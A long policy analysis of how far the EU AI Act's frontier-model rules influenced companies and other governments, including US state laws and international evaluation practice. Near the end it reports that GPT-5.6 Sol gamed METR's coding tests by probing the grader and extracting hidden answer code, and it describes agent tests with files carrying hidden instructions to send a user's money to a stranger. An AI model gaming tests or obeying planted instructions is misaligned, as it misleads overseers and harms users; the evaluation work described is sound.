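OpenAI's public framework includes manipulation but sets no capability tiers for it, while each of the other risks has three. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor how people use the model after release instead of relying on tests beforehand. Under the Code, a developer must set measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI may have put more detail in the version it sends to the AI Office, but other governments and customers cannot see that version.

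OpenAI also promises less about outside testing in its public document, which people in Brazil or Canada might rely on, than it promised the EU. It writes that it "may" obtain input from independent evaluators, although signatories normally have to use them before releasing a model with systemic risk.

OpenAI also explicitly limits some commitments to Europe. It promises to update a Model Report if its reasons for accepting a model's risks are seriously undermined, but only for models subject to the AI Act. Its Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its most capable models in the EU, and that subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". An American company in the group is responsible for complying with the Californian law. But the sections on capability tiers, testing and the protection of model weights do not distinguish between markets. Given the costs, we would expect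 roughly this pattern of shared technical work and separate legal administration.

### Did the companies influence Brussels first?

Several developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. It also thinks that the principles behind these policies helped inform the EU's Code and American state laws. The companies may therefore have influenced the EU, at least on the basic idea that a developer should measure dangerous capabilities and strengthen its protections as those capabilities grow.

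OpenAI gives a slightly different account. In its governance framework, it credits METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, with first proposing responsible scaling policies. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* notes that the company published its Preparedness Framework after the Bletchley summit. The British government could claim some credit for that timing, but Anthropic's policy came out before the summit. Each company has an interest in presenting itself as a pioneer, but all these accounts place the idea well before the Code.

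*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's safety measures with what companies were already doing. Where these overlap, a Brussels effect is hard to detect. If a developer already tested its models for biological risks in 2024, its continued testing for American customers in 2026 is not evidence that the Code influenced it. European rules could still have changed how thoroughly it tested, but proving that would require records of tests from before and after the rules were introduced.

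The Code did add some requirements. Developers must now report to a regulator by set deadlines and must normally use independent evaluators who meet certain standards. They must also divide responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: oversight, ownership of risks, support and monitoring, and assurance (checking that the rest of the system works). The paper relates these rules to best practice in other safety-critical industries, so they were not simply a record of what AI companies already did.

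Experts outside Europe also use the Code as a reference. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft showing how a hypothetical developer might write its policy. METR based it mainly on the Code, and to a lesser extent on existing company policies and the Californian law. An American developer that used this draft could adopt European requirements without consulting the Code. But METR warned that its example might not fully comply with the Code and was not state of the art.

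Developers have other reasons to change. California requires them to publish a framework, so OpenAI would have needed one even if the EU had done nothing. In Washington, six companies, including Meta, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If Meta starts using outside auditors in 2027, that agreement will be a better explanation than the European Code, which Meta refused to sign.

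### Anthropic's pause pledge

A rule can also influence a company by stopping it from abandoning a promise. Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

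By then, Anthropic had already signed the Code, and the Act's duties had applied for more than six months. The Code contains a similar rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The summary includes no exception for a developer that is behind its competitors.

The Code did not stop Anthropic from removing the pledge, but it may still limit what Anthropic can do. If Anthropic judged a model's risks unacceptable while a competitor was about to release an equally powerful model, its own policy would no longer commit it to a pause, but going ahead would break the Code. The outcome would then depend on the AI Office, which could not impose fines in February 2026 but can now.

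That protection has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could loosen them and defend the change to the AI Office. Second, the Act applies only to developers that place models on the EU market, apart from some internal uses that affect people there. If Anthropic kept a dangerous model for its own research, the old pledge would have limited it more clearly than European law does.

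Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their own safety policies separate from the documents they use to meet legal requirements. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including where this goes beyond the law. Each company therefore has legal requirements that it cannot change alone and voluntary promises that it can withdraw. If the EU wants to prevent companies from withdrawing the important promises worldwide, it has to make them legal requirements.

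### British tests and worldwide products

The UK has no frontier AI law for developers to apply elsewhere, but its testing can change products sold worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, fixed the weaknesses that the UK's AISI had found in their safeguards. It is hard to tell how much credit the UK deserves. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) mentions the company's work with AISI alongside its work with CAISI, the US government's counterpart, and other outside testers. If several testers find similar weaknesses, the developer might have made the same changes without AISI.

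### Features withheld from Europe

Companies sometimes respond to European rules by changing their products only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung cite Tesla, which used a software update to restrict its Autopilot driving system in Europe after driver-assistance rules changed in 2018, but left its cars in other countries unchanged. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a broader pattern in which American companies that resented EU digital regulation redesigned only their European services.

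Some companies have withheld AI products from the EU or restricted their use there. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. It began offering the features on European iPhones in spring 2025. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, did not let companies based in the EU use the versions that could process images.

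None of these companies was responding to the duties on frontier models, which did not yet apply. The examples still show that companies do not always extend a large market's rules to the rest of the world, or even offer every product in that market. If OpenAI kept a new voice function out of Europe but sold the underlying model there, it would still have to assess and secure that model under the Act. It could avoid those duties only by keeping the whole model off the European market.

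Companies may apply EU requirements for labelling AI-generated content worldwide. OpenAI has signed an EU code on marking such content. It reports that it is extending its invisible watermarks from images to audio and working on ways to mark text, and it doesn't mention limiting this to European users. In 2022 Engler expected companies to tell website visitors worldwide when they were talking to a chatbot, because a separate European version would be more trouble than it was worth. The argument is even stronger for watermarks, since someone can create an image in Texas and post it in France minutes later. However, OpenAI was working on labels before it signed the code, so the EU may have sped up a change already under way.

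### Chinese and open-weight developers

The Commission's list of signatories does not include the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison listed no safety framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had promised in Seoul to publish one. If Chinese developers have not even published safety frameworks, the Code can hardly have become a worldwide norm.

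According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission also sent requests for information to Chinese companies in August 2026 but did not name them. If these companies comply, they may still limit the changes to Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that companies often make separate products for China, and thought a company that already divides its products this way is more likely to continue.

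Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which limits their ability to treat Europe differently. Such a developer cannot switch on a filter for Europeans alone, because users run the model on their own computers. It could use its licence to exclude Europe, as Meta did, but could not easily stop Europeans from downloading a copy. If it removed dangerous data before training to satisfy the EU, users everywhere would get the safer model. If it relied on training the model to refuse harmful requests, users anywhere could undo that with further training.

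The EU also has less leverage over a company that gives its model away. The Commission could fine the company for a breach, but might struggle to collect the money if the company has no assets in Europe. Losing European customers matters less to a developer that earns nothing from them, and an order to withdraw the model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

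## Have other governments adopted similar rules because of the EU?

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have passed laws on frontier models since December 2024. Each law partly resembles the EU's, but there is little evidence that the EU caused the resemblance. The three American laws share whole passages with one another and use none of the EU's central terms. Their drafters relied mainly on safety frameworks that developers had published and on a report by Californian experts.

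### Four laws beside the EU's

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the amended rules. Illinois adopted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in mid-2026. South Korea's AI Basic Act covers AI in general, but one article imposes safety duties on companies with the largest systems.

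| Law | Training threshold (operations) | Published framework | Evaluation duty | External audit | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | 10^25 | Summary only, where needed | Yes, with detailed rules in the Code | External tests of the model, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
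| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes, with redactions | Developer describes its own assessments and publishes summaries | None | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Yes, with redactions | As in California | None | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 1 January 2027 |
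| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Yes, with redactions | As in California | Every year from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions | No | Yes; results go to the science ministry | None | No fixed deadline | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026; no fines for at least the first year |

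The other four laws set thresholds ten times higher than the EU's, so the hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 3.6 × 10^25 training operations would fall well within the EU's top category but well below their thresholds. Only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, the gap in coverage will matter less each year.

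The American laws also have a revenue test, which the EU rules do not. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. In the EU, a start-up with revenue of $50 million that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have every duty that applies to a model with systemic risk. In California, it would only have to publish basic facts about the model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not face the civil penalties in the table, which all three states reserve for large developers.

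### Similar documents, weaker duties

The three states' rules match the Code of Practice most closely in requiring a framework. A large developer must write and publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, decides whether to release a model, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that has already written a Framework and a Model Report for the EU could reuse much of their content.

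The Code is much more specific about the work behind those documents, including the skills of the evaluators, the time they need and the version of the model they must be able to test. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 by explaining that it rarely uses outside evaluators, while the Code would normally require it to use them.

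But California holds developers to what they publish. A large developer that promises to test every model for biological risks and then skips a test breaks the law, even though the law never required that test. It can later weaken the promise if it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The Code gives developers less freedom to weaken their promises, because the AI Office can question their criteria.

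The American laws also cover fewer dangers than the Code. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The laws omit large-scale manipulation, the Code's fourth specified risk. The cyberattack wording also excludes attacks in which a criminal closely directs the model through each step, because the criminal is providing human oversight.

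Even the shorter incident deadlines are less strict than they look, because all three states require a report on stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. Signatories to the EU's Code must report the theft itself within five days. In California, the July attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a critical safety incident only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the Code, the attack could have qualified as a serious cybersecurity breach.

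Penalties differ even more. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million in the EU, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. New York's original text allowed fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the amendments cut both figures by 90%. The European Commission can withdraw a dangerous model from the market, but none of the three states expressly gives its officials that power. Publicity may do more than the fines to make large companies comply.

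### Where the American states ask for more

Most of what a developer writes for the EU's AI Office stays confidential, but the American laws require developers to publish their frameworks, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets, security and public safety. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Researchers and rival companies can then check whether it has followed its own rules. Illinois also requires the summaries for each new model in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier to compare.

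All three states also cover models that a developer uses only inside the company, which the EU's rules mostly leave out. A large developer's framework must explain how it deals with the possibility that such a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the laws do not set a standard for the assessments. Still, California could learn about a dangerous unreleased model months before the European Commission had any right to a full risk assessment.

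From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

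The Illinois General Assembly gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require auditors to read this material on its premises and may restrict their notes. Auditors must report any significant breach, assess the developer's internal controls and describe how they reached their conclusions. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

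External evaluators under the EU's Code test what a model can do, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework. If a developer had promised five tests for biological risks, the auditor would look for evidence that staff had carried out all five and that managers had acted on the results. The auditor would not have to repeat the tests or decide whether a sixth was necessary. A developer could therefore pass its audit with poor tests, or fail it even if external evaluators considered its model safe.

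### What the states copied from one another

Legislators who copy a law often leave obvious traces. California's SB 53 planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, a separate bill in the state's House, had the same title as California's law and proposed a cluster called "ILCompute". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an earlier Senate bill with the same title as the law Illinois eventually adopted, also proposed ILCompute.

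The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's lawmakers replaced much of their original text with California's. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the California and New York laws.

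The three laws have no comparable link to the EU. They regulate "frontier models" and "catastrophic risk" rather than the EU's "general-purpose AI models" and "systemic risk", and they don't use the EU's concept of placing a model on the market. Each requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards, so the EU could still influence them through the ISO, but that is a much weaker link than copied text.

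In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's lawmakers named sources for the law other than the EU. They credited the major developers with making safety frameworks an "industry best practice" but complained that not all of these companies disclosed enough. New York's lawmakers repeated this almost word for word. The Californian findings also endorse the principles of an expert group on frontier AI that Governor Newsom had convened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) found that the law adopted key elements of the group's report.

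Politicians have reasons not to credit a foreign law, so their silence about the EU is weak evidence that it had no influence. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as a sign of the state's own leadership. In his signing statement, Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Saying that the EU had acted first would have weakened that message. The wording of the laws is better evidence of EU influence than what their sponsors said about them.

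### Which came first?

The EU's Code could have had some influence on California's SB 53. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025. *Artificial intelligence models*, a bill analysis from the California Legislature, dates the amendments that gave SB 53 its final form to 5 September, eight weeks later. The bill's drafters could have read the final Code in that time, and its public drafts before that.

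But most of the main ideas were already in American politics. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure that all four laws now use. In August 2024 California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which used the same figure and required a published safety protocol, annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Newsom vetoed it that September, before the experts had produced a first draft of the Code. New York's legislature also passed the first version of the RAISE Act a month before the Code was final.

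The 72-hour reporting deadline in New York and Illinois may not reflect European influence, even though the GDPR gives companies the same amount of time to report a data breach. New York's financial regulator has long had a 72-hour deadline for cybersecurity incidents, and the office that will supervise frontier developers is part of that regulator. Illinois then adopted a law modelled partly on New York's, so it could also have arrived at the deadline without looking at the GDPR.

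Illinois's audit requirement may have a weak connection to a different EU law, the Digital Services Act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the requirement to the audits that the Act requires of large online platforms. It describes a general trend that includes a South Carolina law on online services for children, and does not claim that Illinois copied the EU. SB 1047 was a closer model because it was an American bill about the same kind of AI.

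### The bill that would have recognised the Code

The clearest reference to the EU appears in another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. As introduced, it would have shielded a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The other way to qualify was to agree to let a federal agency test its models.

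Such a clause would have made signing the Code useful in American courts. Suppose someone used a model in an attack that killed 100 people, and the victims' families sued the developer in Illinois. The developer could have avoided liability if it had a suitable protocol and had committed itself to the Code. EU rules would then have had a direct legal effect outside Europe, and developers would have had a reason to keep following the Code even if they left the European market.

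The law Illinois enacted has no such clause. Like the California and New York laws, it lets developers meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal rules, but not foreign ones. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. The unsuccessful proposal still shows that at least one American legislator regarded the Code as an acceptable substitute for state rules.

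The EU could also have influenced these laws through the corporate lobbying that Bradford describes. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, and the Daily Herald reports that both supported SB 315 as it went through the legislature. But they were already complying with California's law, which would have given them the same reason to want similar rules for their rivals. They may also have wanted to look responsible or avoid stricter rules. The Code cannot explain why they supported an annual audit, because it does not require one.

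### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act looks more like the EU's AI Act. It sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, recruitment and lending, much as the EU does for high-risk systems. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and some foreign companies must appoint a local representative. South Korea's parliament passed the Act in December 2024, almost five months after the EU's took effect, and its drafters had been able to follow the European negotiations for years.

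The part on frontier models is harder to trace to the EU. A company whose system exceeds the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. These duties resemble the short list in the EU's Article 55. They cannot have been based on the Code, which was still in draft. South Korea also set its threshold at the American figure of 10^26 operations, and its implementing decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its effects could be.

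South Korea's law may also have drawn on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Samsung and Naver agreed to at the summit the country hosted in Seoul seven months earlier. The law seems to combine both influences, with the European one clearer in its general structure than in its rules on frontier models. Its fine of about $20,000 is small for a frontier developer, so the ministry will depend mainly on cooperation.

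### Risk tiers without much on frontier models

Elsewhere, the EU's influence is easier to see in rules on how people use AI. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026 and sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. Like the older part of the EU's Act, it ties the main duties to a system's use, so software that screens patients faces stricter rules than software that recommends films. This approach gives frontier developers little guidance on how to test a new model before anyone has built a product on it.

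Brazil's Senate approved a bill with similar tiers in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies would also have to approve it for it to become law. The Senate's text includes some duties for general-purpose systems with "systemic risk", a phrase that suggests EU influence much more clearly than anything in the American laws. The text has far less detail than the Code on how to evaluate a model.

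The two countries show that a list of "EU-style" AI laws can mislead. A government may borrow the tiers because they make it easy to organise a law covering many technologies. Its law then counts as European influence on AI regulation, even though it may not require frontier developers to change anything.

### Japan and China

Japan chose to promote AI instead of setting detailed duties for developers. Under its AI law of May 2025, the government creates a national strategy and asks companies to cooperate. Officials can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies, but the law contains no fines. A developer that released an untested model would risk government criticism and losing customers. Japan revised its data protection law in response to the GDPR, so its approach to AI suggests that EU influence in one area of law does not automatically extend to another.

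China regulates AI more strictly than Japan, but largely for different reasons than the EU. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Officials pay close attention to political content. These rules came a year before the EU's Act entered into force, so China cannot have copied the final text. They go further than the EU's in one respect, because Chinese authorities can in practice delay a public launch, while developers in the EU don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

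China's rules also show the limits of comparing laws by how strict they are. A model that refuses to discuss a banned political subject may satisfy Chinese censors and still help someone design a weapon. Passing either a censorship test or a weapons test would not show an American developer whether its model could pass the other.

### Mutual learning

Crum expected governments to learn from one another instead of adopting the EU's rules. He published his article in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, so he could not test the idea on these laws. He reasoned that a law meant as a global standard should be clear and coherent, whereas the AI Act is procedural and leaves much to be settled through later experience. He also thought companies might welcome some regulation because it would help customers trust their products, which fits OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois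 bill.

The table supports much of this. New York adopted California's definitions but kept its own shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois then adopted the shorter deadline and added an audit. Each state copied selectively and changed what it copied. The threshold of 10^26 operations also spread after Biden's order introduced it, although Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

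Crum's theory supposes that states learn from one another's results, but they could hardly have done so here. When Hochul signed New York's final text, California's law had been in force for less than three months, and California does not have to publish its first report on incidents until January 2027. New York's lawmakers may have adopted California's definitions mainly to spare developers two sets of rules, or because the companies found California's version easier to accept.

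Governments could soon start learning from each other's rules. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer, and must consider thresholds in international standards. New York and Illinois will publish annual reports that can recommend changes to their laws. If Illinois's first audits in 2028 find problems missing from companies' own reports, the European Commission might want to copy the audit requirement when it next revises the Code, as experimentalist governance would allow.

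California's rules also affect developers abroad, in competition with the Brussels effect. Crowell & Moring point out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in the state, which in effect includes every major frontier developer in the world. A company in Paris or Beijing may therefore have to publish a framework because of Californian law. The law requires publication on a public website, so readers in Europe will probably benefit too.

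### Would copying the EU spread its weaknesses?

Crum also discusses Almada and Radu (2024), who worry less about whether other governments will copy the AI Act than about the effects if they do. They argue that the Act relies on the methods of product safety law, which are too limited for its aim of protecting fundamental rights. Governments that copied it could reproduce that weakness, and the EU's success in exporting the law might undermine the values behind it.

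The EU had a legal reason for this design. It can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the aim of protecting fundamental rights does not give it that power by itself. It therefore relied mainly on its power to regulate the internal market and treated AI largely as a product. Product safety rules work well when officials can estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, such as a toaster fire. They work less well for a welfare agency's software that puts thousands of applicants at a slight disadvantage, because no single decision looks like an accident. Private standards bodies also work out many of the details, and their engineers have no special authority to decide what equality or privacy requires.

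Other countries do not have the EU's constitutional limits, so a government that copied the Act closely would adopt a compromise it did not need. This concern applies most to countries like Vietnam that borrow the risk tiers. It applies less to Brazil, because the Senate's bill also gives rights to people affected by AI, including the right to an explanation and, in some cases, the right to challenge a decision.

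The three American laws do not support the warning, because the states did not copy the product safety model. They do protect rights less than the EU does, since they count only deaths, serious injuries and property damage towards a catastrophic risk. If a model helped a company illegally track millions of people, the laws would not treat that as a catastrophe. The Code at least requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide which risks are systemic. Legislators who ignored the EU's approach to frontier models may therefore have protected rights less than those who copied it.

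## Are governments agreeing on how to test frontier models?

Governments agree on the general principles of testing frontier models, and their testing bodies have started to write these down. They have not yet agreed on how to run or score the most important tests, which measure what AI agents can do without supervision. Until they do, officials cannot compare the results, so a legal duty to evaluate models is less useful than it seems.

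Suppose a developer tells a regulator in Brussels that its model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and another developer tells a regulator in Sacramento that its model completed 60% of a set. The second model may be more dangerous, or its developer may have given it more time, counted the best of ten attempts or chosen easier tasks. Without those details, neither regulator can tell which model needs stronger safeguards, or rely on the other's findings instead of repeating the tests.

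### How the same model gets different scores

Evaluators make many choices that affect a score. They write the prompt that explains the task, and a clearer prompt may help the model. They decide which tools the model gets, such as the ability to run code and check its work. They also limit how long it can work, usually in tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit, so a tester with a much lower limit would probably have reported weaker performance.

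The number of attempts can matter even more. Take a model with a 20% chance of completing a task each time it tries, and give it ten independent attempts. Its average score will be about 20%. If the evaluator instead counts the task as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the chance of solving it is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89

The same model can therefore score 20% or 89%, and both figures are correct. The lower figure is more useful to a customer who needs the model to work every time, and the higher figure is more useful to a government worried about attackers who can keep trying.

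Evaluators must also decide what counts as success. They may give partial credit or have another AI model do the grading. And they need a rule for scoring a model that gets the right answer by cheating.

### METR's three estimates for one model

In June 2026, changing only the rule on cheating altered an estimate more than 20-fold. METR, an American non-profit, was measuring the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

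GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out how METR would check the final answer. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
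|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats a copied answer as proof of skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

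The choice also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. A common scoring rule would not be enough to make results comparable, because METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats.

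METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A government relying on such a report would need to know the terms of the contract as well as the test settings.

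### The network's joint tests

Public testing bodies work together on these problems through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have since dropped "safety" from the name to reflect a focus on the science of measurement.

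The International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. Members tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and AISI's Inspect, and recorded how their methods differed so that they could discuss the effect on the results, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led a second exercise on testing models in different languages (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

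The third exercise, on AI agents, was the largest so far. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the US, although the evaluators used a set of hacking tasks adapted by the American institute, CAISI. They focused more on what affects a test result than on the models, which they kept anonymous.

Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Two other models then judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people checked those judgments.

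Under the scoring rules, an agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but failed a harmless one if it refused. An agent that refused everything would score 100% on the malicious tasks and zero on the harmless ones, so its overall score would depend entirely on how many of each the evaluators included.

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two judge models disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of verdicts and were more lenient in most languages. If one institute used people and another used the better of these judges, they could disagree about whether an agent was safe on almost one task in four. AISI concluded that such models cannot yet reliably replace human evaluators. Many institutes will still be tempted to use them, because paying people to read thousands of long transcripts is expensive.

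AISI led the other half, which covered hacking. AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two sets of practice challenges. One set had 40 professional-level tasks, and the other had 79 tasks that proved much easier. All three started with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then changed individual settings and held the rest constant.

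In this exercise, most changes in method did not greatly affect the results, although earlier exercises had suggested that even small ones could. Seah and colleagues had not fully expected this. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference to the overall success rate, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of task set had the largest effect.

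Evaluators still can't ignore the other settings. When the network removed the tool for running Python, a programming language, the models often ran Python through a different tool. On the easier task set, this raised one model's token use 13-fold and the other's 120-fold, so they might have failed under a tight token limit. The network also tested only two fairly weak models, and a token limit that was generous for them could hold back a stronger one.

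Other findings raised problems for comparing results. On the easier task set, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, so its score could depend heavily on how evaluators counted attempts. The models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but an evaluator who did not read the transcripts might have blamed every failure on the model.

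One model did worse at higher "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, while the other barely changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that the second model barely changed because it also had settings that excluded unlikely words. Two laboratories that report the same temperature may therefore be running different tests if their other settings differ. The full report and UK AISI's summary differ on which model got worse.

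The joint work has continued on a smaller scale. In June 2026 Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a study of how agents expose sensitive data in routine use, without an attack. They chose the subject partly because people and automated judges can disagree about what a task requires.

### The guidance of July 2026

In April 2026 the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised that the UK would publish in July best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The network completed the document, its first best-practice guidance, in time for a July meeting in Seoul. The guidance is mainly for independent evaluators.

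The guidance explains how to define what a test should measure, choose a suitable benchmark, adjust prompts and settings, keep records and look for errors. Much of this is ordinary laboratory practice, but it would solve part of the regulators' problem, because evaluators who followed it would have to record the model version, settings, prompts and scoring method. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says it builds on guidance from NIST, so the US has influenced the common method too.

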